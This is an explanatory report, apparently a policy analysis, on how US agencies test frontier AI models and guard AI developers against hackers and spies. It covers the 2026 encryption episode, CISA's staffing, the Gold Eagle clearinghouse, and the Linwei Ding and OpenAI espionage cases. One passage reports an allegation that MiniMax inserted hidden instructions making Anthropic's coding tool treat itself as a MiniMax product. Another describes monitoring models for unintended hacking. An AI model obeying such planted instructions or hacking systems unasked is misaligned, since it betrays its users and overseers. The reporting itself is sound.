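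Some critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The move could also make CAISI's work more useful to the NSA, because its findings could reach the NSA's director through Kratsios and Cairncross, who are among the officials the director must consult about covered frontier models. But the critics' concern is hard to dismiss while the reports remain private, because outsiders could not tell whether a finding had been altered.

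### What the testers do

A tester who wants to find out whether a model can break into a network might build a small imitation network on isolated machines and plant some flaws in it. The tester gives the model a set of hacking tools and a goal, such as reading a file on the best-protected server. The tester runs the exercise many times, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and then reads the records of the failures. A model that failed because one of its tools was broken may be as dangerous as one that succeeded.

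A CAISI research scientist would do much of this with tasks that are not secret. They would write software that runs many tasks automatically, compare the model with earlier ones, and give the developer the results. Because CAISI belongs to a standards laboratory, the job also includes developing methods companies can use on their own models.

NSA testers can use classified material. For example, they could copy the layout of a real military network, or check whether the model finds a software flaw that the NSA knows about but the software's maker does not. Their results would help the director decide whether a model is a covered frontier model. The testers may not be able to tell the developer exactly what its model did, which would make the problem harder to fix.

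The government hasn't published how the two divide the work. CAISI is not among the three bodies that had to develop the benchmark, although Reuters says it plays a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack the best models in tests and to handle an encryption crisis. That may be unfair to CAISI, which has been testing leading models since 2024, but with $10 million a year it could hardly replace the NSA.

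The NSA also has a use for the models it tests. Current and former officials told the New York Times that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of US military networks, and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Testing whether a model can break into a network also shows whether the NSA could use it for that purpose.

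### The encryption episode of 2026

The best-documented case of testers finding something that needed protection began in the summer of 2026. Much internet encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant, but today's computers can't recover them from the result in any practical amount of time. A mathematical shortcut for reversing these calculations could let someone read private messages or impersonate a bank without stealing any passwords.

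Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption, VandeHei reports. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. By this account, the government knew about the discoveries because the companies chose to report them.

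The NSA responded by asking the developers to pause their cryptography research. It wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report described in Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). Sources said Anthropic's research had been on hold since October, Google's had practically stopped in November, and OpenAI had also paused, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News. VandeHei was less certain that every company had complied.

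Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work and use it to break encryption. This kind of secret is especially hard to protect because a mathematical method might fit in a short email or in one researcher's memory, so limiting output speed does little to help. The developer also has to guard the model, because someone who stole it could ask it to find the method again. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

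The secret was kept for months, but by late November there were rumours that AI was close to breaking encryption. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on two post-quantum standards, newer forms of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that independent cryptographers said the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic later said this research was unrelated to the weaknesses it had reported to the government.

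On 2 December, the NSA told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. They already faced a 1 January deadline under the agency's existing rules (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography, and that these discoveries and quantum computing together posed a "significant threat" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). But in a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said that recent advances in AI did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

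Both statements can be true. Foreign states are already storing encrypted messages, hoping to read them later, so a message that must stay secret for ten years is at risk even if nobody can read it today. Replacing encryption is also slow, partly because some of it can't be changed without replacing the equipment it is built into. Still, the messages confused even cybersecurity experts, and the price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged. Eight companies, including Apple, Microsoft and the three AI developers, urged organisations to switch as soon as possible. British officials confirmed the discovery and also saw no immediate threat.

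The government and the companies coordinated their next statements more carefully. On 5 December, the White House circulated a statement from Anthropic and OpenAI, along with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also leads Trump's task force on AI. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), a US official said that bank accounts were safe and nobody needed to hoard food. The two companies said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and that they would move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

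The NSA is now considering longer-lasting controls, Geo News reports. People in the AI industry might need a US security clearance to do sensitive cryptographic work, and the NSA would see any significant finding first. The agency has shown the proposals to AI companies, but it is unclear whether they would be formal rules or who would enforce them. A clearance requirement would be the government's strictest restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when it tried and failed to control advanced encryption programs.

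The companies' positions are mixed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such sensitive research happens and "who sees what when". Yet OpenAI and Anthropic cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The security expert Christopher Soghoian said the NSA's effort was doomed because foreign companies would do the research anyway. The controls could shut out many of the people best able to help, since American developers employ foreign experts. Some cryptographers might also lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

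The case for a pause is strongest if China's quickest route to these methods is to steal them. If Chinese developers are likely to find them independently, a pause mostly uses up the Americans' lead. According to one source, the pause delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. But those estimates are about AI in general, and the gap in cryptography may be larger or smaller. A short pause that gave organisations time to start replacing their encryption may have been worthwhile. A permanent restriction would be harder to justify, because defenders also need to know which of the methods they rely on are weak.

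## What part does CISA play?

AI developers can go to CISA for help against hackers if they would rather not deal with an intelligence service. Congress created the agency in 2018 as part of the Department of Homeland Security. It defends the government's civilian networks and helps the companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, hospitals and banks. But it lost about a third of its staff in the first year of Trump's second term, and the White House has since given much of the new work on AI to other bodies.

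### What CISA can do for a developer

CISA can issue binding operational directives, which order civilian federal agencies to secure their systems. After the order of 2 June, it issued one requiring agencies to deal first with the software flaws that attackers are most likely to exploit. These directives generally don't apply to private companies, as the law firm Wiley explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), so a developer can decline CISA's help or ignore its advice.

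Infrastructure companies may soon have one binding duty to CISA: reporting serious cyberattacks within 72 hours. A 2022 law will require these reports, and in September 2026 CISA was finalising the regulation to implement it, according to Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*. The final wording will determine which AI developers the regulation covers.

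CISA's other services are voluntary. A developer can read its public alerts without contacting the agency. These alerts describe a flaw that attackers are exploiting or the methods of a particular group, and the developer's security team uses them to check whether its systems are exposed.

A company can also sign up to have CISA regularly scan its internet-connected systems and send it a list of the known weaknesses it finds. A scan might find a forgotten test server that an intruder could use to get in, but it wouldn't show whether an employee could copy model weights from the internal network.

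After a break-in, the company can ask CISA for incident response. CISA's staff would go through the logs to find out how the attackers got in and whether they are still there, then help remove them. A private firm can do this too, but CISA may recognise the attackers from a case at a federal agency.

In a tabletop exercise, people prepare for a real incident by talking through an imaginary one. For an AI lab, the scenario might involve someone copying model weights out of a data centre at night. The participants would have to decide who can shut down the servers and when to call the FBI.

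Companies can share information with CISA, and with each other, under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Lawyers call this law "CISA 2015", although it is older than the agency. The law protects companies from lawsuits over the threat information they share, from antitrust claims when competitors cooperate, and from regulators who might use the information against them. But its definition of a threat excludes acts that only break a consumer contract, so it may not cover everything developers know about distillation, which a rival can carry out through ordinary customer accounts.

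The law also keeps coming close to lapsing. In February 2026, Congress extended it only until the end of September. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) described it as close to expiring, so Congress had apparently extended it again for a short time. A developer's lawyers may hesitate to approve a long-term arrangement under a law that could soon expire.

### AI posts and the staff shortage

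Lisa Einstein became CISA's first chief AI officer in August 2024. She had already helped write the agency's AI roadmap and run the first AI tabletop exercise between government and industry, according to Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer* (2024). She had also led a trial of AI tools that search for software flaws. The job thus involved both using AI and protecting it.

CISA has since lost much of this expertise. By June 2026, more than a thousand people had left, including many of its key AI security experts, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported. In 2025, the White House ordered a centre where organisations would exchange intelligence on AI security, but plans for it have also moved slowly. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, then CISA's cybersecurity head and now its acting director, could report only an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according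 to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

The agency is now trying to rebuild. Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*, and Sabin (2026), in *U.S. cyber leadership vacuum meets the AI era*, give these figures:

| Date | Staffing |
|---|---|
| First year of Trump's second term | About a third of staff leave, through cuts and attrition |
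| Late June 2026 | Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin promises to refill about 600 jobs and calls CISA "about half-staffed" for its needs |
| 9 September 2026 | About 250 recruits have passed screening and are waiting for security clearances |
| November 2026 | About 400 candidates are going through hiring or clearance, and CISA plans at least 600 further hires |

If all of these people join, CISA will have replaced roughly as many staff as it lost. But the November figure may include some recruits who were already waiting in September, and newcomers won't have the same experience or contacts. Andersen's priorities are the operational, cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications divisions, and regional staff. He didn't list AI specialists separately, so a developer that calls CISA in 2027 may reach someone who is good at defending networks but has never worked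 on a large model.

The shortage had already affected CISA's AI work by the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos showed how good models had become at hacking. In *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), two sources told Axios that CISA had a secondary role in the government's response. An industry source said that companies no longer knew whom to share threat intelligence with, and that CISA's remaining staff seemed less free to work with them. According to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), the agency didn't get full access to Mythos Preview, an early version of the model, until June, and the White House still hadn't given it clear guidance.

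Hiring alone may not fix this, because the agency's services and leadership are also unsettled. McKay (2026) reports in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that CISA has scaled back its help for infrastructure operators. In October it began a year-long review of its services, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy institute, noted in June that the White House wanted to cut CISA's budget by another $700 million.

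CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office. His nominee, Michael LoSapio, is the chief information security officer of Palantir, a data analysis company that works for the government. LoSapio had his Senate hearing on 19 November and faces opposition from both parties. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, said he had failed to explain why CISA needs more resources. The agency says he has the technical expertise and experience for the job.

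### The clearinghouse for software flaws

AI models now find software flaws faster than people can fix them. In its 2 June order, the White House gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The administration launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, about two weeks late, and said it was already receiving reports.

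The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, with contributions from CISA and the Defense Department, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. CISA plays a practical part because the clearinghouse uses VINCE, the platform through which the agency already handles reports of flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE. In September, CISA was moving to a new version, VINCE-NT, Poireault (2026) reports in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*.

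Suppose an engineer uses an AI model to search an open-source library, free code that thousands of programs share, and the model finds a flaw. The engineer reports it through VINCE, which anyone can use. Automated tools check whether the flaw is real, discard duplicate reports and rank the rest by urgency. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center can then tell the library's maintainers privately, so they can write a fix before attackers learn of the problem. Gold Eagle passes the fix to software vendors, federal agencies and infrastructure operators. It also tries to stop several teams from searching the same code while nobody looks at the rest.

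Most of this work protects the public from hackers who use AI. It matters to AI developers too, partly because they supply the models, including Mythos, that look for flaws. They also run a lot of open-source software, and a flaw in it could give a spy a way into the network where they keep their model weights.

A break-in at the clearinghouse could also make such a theft easier. The disclosure expert Katie Moussouris called a central store of unfixed flaws "a juicy target for adversaries" in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). A foreign service that got into VINCE might find a way into many companies at once. The people who guard the platform therefore also protect AI labs, even if no lab is their client.

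Experts disagree about whether the government should do this. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of an AI coding security company, said the private sector was doing well without it. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, has set up a similar scheme called Akrites with backing from Anthropic and Microsoft, and the security company Chainguard has launched another, Athena. Stamos would rather restore CISA's staff and partnerships, because Congress gave CISA this role. Moussouris also objected to the Treasury's role. She said researchers and software makers have learned to trust the CERT Coordination Center over decades and have working relationships with CISA, but have no such ties to the Treasury. The Treasury does have links with the large banks, which were among the first companies to use Mythos.

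Gold Eagle can help most at the end of the process, when someone has to tell a water company which of a hundred fixes to install first. Government agencies know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, information that software makers often lack. Speed matters, since the security firm Mandiant found in March that fixes were arriving an average of seven days after attackers began exploiting a flaw. Gold Eagle can do less about the search for flaws, because participation is voluntary and researchers around the world will keep scanning what they like and reporting to whoever maintains the code.

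A lack of money may limit it further, because the administration built Gold Eagle from existing resources. Moussouris said the CERT Coordination Center didn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also urged the Treasury to record a baseline so that people could later tell whether the clearinghouse had helped. The government doesn't appear to have published a baseline or a count of the flaws Gold Eagle has helped fix.

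### The Super Intelligence Force and the accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy advanced models should set up four layers of control:

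- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack into systems unintentionally
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members who receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems

These controls mostly address what a model might do, and address its theft only indirectly. A company could satisfy all four layers and still have weak defences against spies. The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. None of the four layers gives CISA or any other agency a role in checking that they do.

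Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project, according to Geller (2026) in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. A month later, the agency was still missing from public discussion of the force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reports that experts warned that without CISA, the force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

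The force's meeting on 12 November gives some support to that concern. Its members discussed standards for AI developers and how to get infrastructure companies to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). CISA already collects voluntary reports of attacks and is writing the regulation that will make some of them compulsory. CISA's staff may be helping the force in private, but a company that reads only the public statements could reasonably be unsure whom to contact about an attack.

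Clayton's role grew later that month, when Sean Cairncross left as national cyber director and Clayton temporarily took over. A former CISA official told Sabin that this could concentrate more authority over cybersecurity in the White House. Another former official said that constant turnover had left the country with "no cyber leadership team in place".

The administration says that Clayton will stay only until the Senate confirms his successor, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, and that his other jobs overlap with cybersecurity. A White House spokeswoman cited the force as proof that Trump takes cybersecurity seriously, and described a "whole-of-government approach". This fairly answers the charge of neglect, but it doesn't explain why the main civilian cyber agency has no visible place in the force. Andersen had insisted in June that CISA was ready to play a leading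 role in carrying out the White House's plans for AI security.

### Should AI become a critical infrastructure sector?

The government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and AI isn't one of them. A developer that wants CISA's help as an infrastructure company would probably have to count as part of the information technology sector. In August 2026, the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a separate AI sector with CISA as its lead agency, as Johnson (2026) reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. The sector would cover model designs and weights, the systems that companies use to test models, data centres, specialised chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

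In their proposal, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov argue that many industries now depend on a handful of models, so one attack could disrupt several industries at once. Iranian drones have hit Amazon data centres, and Maksimov considers the infrastructure behind American AI very vulnerable to such attacks and to hacking. She favours CISA because it already manages eight sectors and has experience with problems that spread from one industry to another.

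Designation would give a developer a stronger claim on federal help, much of it free. The developer could get incident response, security software and tailored threat intelligence, and could use Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, a federal system for monitoring networks. It wouldn't need a defence contract, which the NSA requires for its free services. Smaller companies in the sector, such as makers of data centre parts, would probably gain more than Google would. Designation wouldn't in itself impose security standards, but developers might find it harder to argue that the new reporting regulation doesn't apply to them.

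Matt Hayden, a former senior Homeland Security official, thinks the government will eventually treat at least the most advanced models as critical infrastructure. But he noted that it could do so through the existing sectors, and that the space and cloud computing industries have also argued for their own sectors. He also expects agencies to fight over who would lead. The Commerce and Treasury Departments have both taken prominent roles in AI under Trump, and the Treasury already manages Gold Eagle.

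A more immediate objection is that CISA is short of staff. The status affects how agencies divide limited resources, so a new sector would compete with hospitals and water companies for its staff's attention. The administration doesn't appear to have adopted the proposal. If it does so before CISA fills its vacancies, developers might gain a right to ask for help well before CISA has staff available to provide it.

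## Who deals with spies and insiders at AI companies?

An AI company that suspects one of its engineers of spying needs the FBI, because neither the NSA nor CISA can search a house or arrest anyone. The FBI leads counterintelligence inside the United States, finding and stopping foreign spies, and also investigates crimes such as theft. Having both roles helps because a company that finds files missing seldom knows at first whether the employee took them for a foreign state, a competitor or himself.

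### The people who do the work

FBI agents conduct interviews, searches and arrests. They also visit companies before anything has gone wrong. An agent might tell a lab's security team that a foreign service is approaching engineers through fake recruiters, describe the messages to look out for, and leave a phone number. The company doesn't have to tell the agent anything in return.

Intelligence analysts work mostly from records. An analyst could notice that a recruiter who wrote to an engineer at one lab also wrote to people at two others, which no lab could see on its own.

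The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, is less directly involved in individual cases. (Britain's NCSC has the same initials but does a different job.) Its staff draft the national counterintelligence strategy, coordinate the agencies and publish warnings for industry. They can't arrest anyone, so a lab that called them about a suspicious employee would presumably end up talking to the FBI.

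Prosecutors decide whether the evidence supports a charge. Cases from Silicon Valley usually go to the US attorney's office in San Francisco. Its lawyers can charge theft of trade secrets on their own, but they need approval from the Justice Department's National Security Division to charge economic espionage. In February 2023, the Justice and Commerce Departments launched a Disruptive Technology Strike Force to pursue cases of illegal exports, according to *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026).

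### From suspicion to sentence

Most of what a company gives the FBI, it gives voluntarily.

| Stage | What happens | What the company has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Security staff check logs and question the employee | Nothing; US law generally doesn't oblige a company to report stolen trade secrets |
| First contact with the FBI | The company describes what it found; agents may ask it not to alert the suspect | Whatever it chooses |
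| Investigation | Agents collect logs, badge records and laptops, and interview colleagues | Whatever it chooses, unless agents bring a grand jury subpoena or a search warrant |
| Charge | Prosecutors specify what the suspect took | In practice, proof that the information was secret, valuable and reasonably well protected |
| Trial | Employees testify; defence lawyers study the documents | Testimony and documents, if either side subpoenas them |
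| Sentence | The judge considers the harm | An estimate of its losses, if it wants compensation |

The trial is probably what deters companies. To prove that someone stole a secret, prosecutors have to show it to defence lawyers, expert witnesses and usually a jury. A judge can keep the documents from the public, but more people will still have seen them. The company must also explain its security to people looking for gaps in it, because information legally counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it.

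The company will want to lock the suspect out at once, but FBI agents may prefer to watch for a few weeks to find out who else is involved.

Prosecutors can charge theft of trade secrets, which carries up to 10 years in prison per count, or economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years and a $5 million fine, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). To prove economic espionage, they must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government asked for the theft. The U.S. Court of Appeals read the law this way in an earlier case against an engineer named Zheng, and Courthouse News reports that Judge Vince Chhabria adopted the same reading in the case of Linwei Ding.

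### How Linwei Ding took Google's designs

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software that lets thousands of chips train large AI models together, so he had legitimate access to much of what he later took. The Wire China reports that in May 2022 he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up looking for a chief technology officer. He began uploading Google's files that month.

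Ding copied text and screenshots into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google account. This helped him avoid immediate detection, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024). Google's monitoring software was presumably more likely to detect the transfer of original files.

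Prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages, and alleged that 105 documents contained trade secrets. The alleged secrets covered Google's own AI chips, the other chips in its data centres, the software that shares out work among them, and its custom networking hardware. Ding had taken knowledge that would help a rival build the machines for training a model, but the charges didn't involve model weights.

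| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding makes his first uploads |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | He stays in China and helps Rongshu to raise money |
| 2 May 2023 | He finishes the first series of uploads |
| 24 November 2023 | He presents his own start-up, Zhisuan, to investors in Beijing |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files, and Google notices |
| 8 December 2023 | He tells a Google investigator that he isn't leaving and signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
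| 14 December 2023 | He books a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January |
| 26 December 2023 | He resigns |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns of his Beijing presentation, locks his laptop and finds the earlier uploads |
| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his home |

Google therefore took 19 months to find the first uploads, and found them only after a tip about a speech. The company had been logging transfers to services such as Google Drive all along, and its investigators found the old uploads when they reviewed Ding's network history.

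They could have done this three weeks earlier. In early December, Google's security staff had noticed 66 new files, some containing information about employees, and worried that Ding might be planning to poach colleagues. Ding was in China, where it was one in the morning, when the investigator interviewed him by video. The investigator got the signed statement and closed the case.

As a safeguard, Google compared where employees logged in with which doors they opened, to spot anyone who seemed to be in two places at once. But another employee scanned Ding's badge at the office on 4, 6 and 8 December while Ding was abroad, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*.

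The FBI moved much faster, searching Ding's home eight days after the tip and taking his passport the day before his flight. A week later, agents used a second warrant to obtain the contents of his personal accounts, which held the stolen files. However, even a fast investigation can't establish that nobody else has a copy. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone, so Google may have lost little, but it had left him plenty of time to send them. A developer would be safer with software that lets staff read designs without copying them, which RAND recommends at its third security level for weights.

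### What the court decided

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of theft in March 2024. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. The jury convicted him of all 14 in January 2026 after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

On 20 August, less than seven months after Ding's espionage convictions, Judge Chhabria acquitted him on those counts because the prosecution hadn't proved that he meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Prosecutors had pointed out that Ding applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's government and promised to help China gain internationally competitive computing power. His list of prospective customers also included a state-owned supercomputer company. The judge found no sign that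 Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that he intended to give it the secrets. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the ruling as saying that by late 2023 he had at most "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

This is a fine distinction, since a government that buys a supercomputer presumably benefits from it. Adams and Brown think the decision shows how the timing of events, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can weaken proof of intent. It also shows why a company shouldn't assume that a theft with a Chinese buyer is a Chinese intelligence operation.

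On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding also has to pay Google nearly $190,000. He was fined $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). He is appealing against his conviction. A year in prison may not deter many people if a foreign company is offering to make them rich.

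The government then used a penalty that doesn't require proof of espionage. On 19 October it sanctioned Zhisuan, its backer MiraclePlus (a Beijing investment firm) and three MiraclePlus affiliates, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions are based on a 2023 law against foreigners who take part in, or benefit from, a significant theft of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer make significant investments in any of the five.

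The case against MiraclePlus seems odd given that prosecutors told the jury at Ding's trial that he had deceived the firm too. They said he used a fake email address to give it a reference from a Google vice-president he had never met, and downloaded a voice changer the day before the firm was due to call. A deceived investor can still profit from what a founder stole, but the trial evidence doesn't suggest that MiraclePlus organised the theft.

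### Cases still open in December 2026

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the Justice Department's announcement, security cameras had filmed an engineer near the room, which he was not authorised to enter. Prosecutors say he went back on 5 October and looked behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left elsewhere and found a similar device alongside his wallet.

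The FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October. Officials believe he was trying to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November. He is a Saudi national, but he is charged with illegal recording, which requires no link to a foreign state.

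This case came to light in days, while Ding's took 19 months. The faster detection is encouraging, but a recorder behind a television is easier to find than a few hundred PDFs among an engineer's ordinary uploads.

In November, prosecutors charged a Russian man with acting as an agent of Moscow. They allege that he compiled dossiers on employees of a defence technology company, photographed their laptop screens at cafés and followed one woman by car for nearly 30 miles. The indictment doesn't name the company, but *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) identifies it as Palantir. An official in the FBI's Counterintelligence and Espionage Division said the Russian government had "recruited, directed, and funded" him, but no court has yet tested the allegations.

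The Financial Times cited both cases in a 24 November report on how technology companies are responding to state espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report. OpenAI has put private and public meeting rooms in separate areas, and Meta keeps its advanced AI lab in a building that other staff can't enter. OpenAI and Anthropic have both hired former intelligence officers. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for its jobs, and warned that states or competitors might pressure its staff.

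| Case | Is there a link to a foreign state? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and Google | The judge found too little evidence of intent to benefit one | Convicted of theft; appealing |
| Recorder at OpenAI | The charge doesn't require one | Pleaded not guilty |
| Surveillance of Palantir staff | Prosecutors allege Russian direction | Charged |
| False applicants at Anthropic | The company warns of state-backed actors generally | Company's own account |

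None of these is yet a proven case of state espionage against an AI developer, but prosecutors have proved that a state recruited an insider at another kind of technology company. In August 2022, a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Judgment of Acquittal*. The AI cases may look weaker partly because they are newer and partly because capable intelligence services try not to leave evidence that prosecutors can use in public.

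### The accusations about distillation

The broadest official accusation of 2026 concerns distillation, not insiders. In a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens of text from American models in millions of requests since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' model development and said it had made the work much faster and cheaper.

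The agencies alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that MiniMax had inserted hidden instructions to make Anthropic's coding tool treat itself as a MiniMax product. They also argued that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the data DeepSeek had taken from other companies' models.

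Outsiders can't check most of this without the developers' customer records, and some details look wrong. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek took data from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. Their list of models that Moonshot used also includes one that OpenAI had published for anyone to download. These mistakes are a reason to want the evidence behind the main accusation, though they don't show that it is false.

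The agencies wanted developers to alter their models' answers, compare records with one another, and look for accounts with far more usage than is normal for their subscriptions. Developers can decline any of these requests. The FBI mainly warns them, because distillation isn't in itself a crime and breaking a company's terms of use is usually a civil matter.

Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). The three agencies also call it legitimate and useful in research, but they object to the scale and to how the companies got round restrictions on access. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese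 developers called it one factor among several. If those two people are right, stopping it would slow Chinese developers less than the advisory implies.

### The danger of suspecting people by origin

Advisories about Chinese companies and trials of Chinese engineers can easily lead a lab to distrust its Chinese staff. Something similar happened at the Justice Department, which started the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and related crimes linked to China. Prosecutors increasingly used it against academics who had failed to disclose Chinese funding or jobs, often without alleging theft.

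Many of those cases collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology four months later. MIT Technology Review examined 77 of the programme's cases in late 2021 and found that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Prosecutors had convicted only about a quarter of the defendants, though some were still awaiting trial and others were in China, out of reach.

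The Biden administration ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, then head of the National Security Division, said that genuine security concerns had driven the cases, but that grouping them under China's name had given the harmful impression that the department treated people with Chinese ties differently. He said the department would continue to prosecute Chinese espionage without the label. At Ding's trial, the prosecutor Casey Boome told the jury that "it is not a crime to want to help China succeed."

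Defenders of the programme reply that the Chinese government chose the targets. Andrew Lelling, then the US attorney in Massachusetts, argued in 2020 that if France were after American technology, investigators would be looking for French people. China's government does often recruit people of Chinese origin and can put pressure on their relatives at home. But an investigator can infer little from this about any particular employee. Suppose a lab employs 500 people of Chinese origin and two of them are spies. Anyone who suspects the whole group will be wrong about 498 people, and may also overlook someone like Abouammo, who was an American citizen.

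A lab can guard against coercion without treating these employees as suspects. It could explain to all its staff how foreign intelligence services approach people, and give anyone whose family comes under pressure a person to call. Employees who expect to be accused are less likely to call. The alarms that might have caught Ding in 2022 would have worked on anyone, because they track what people copy and where they send it.

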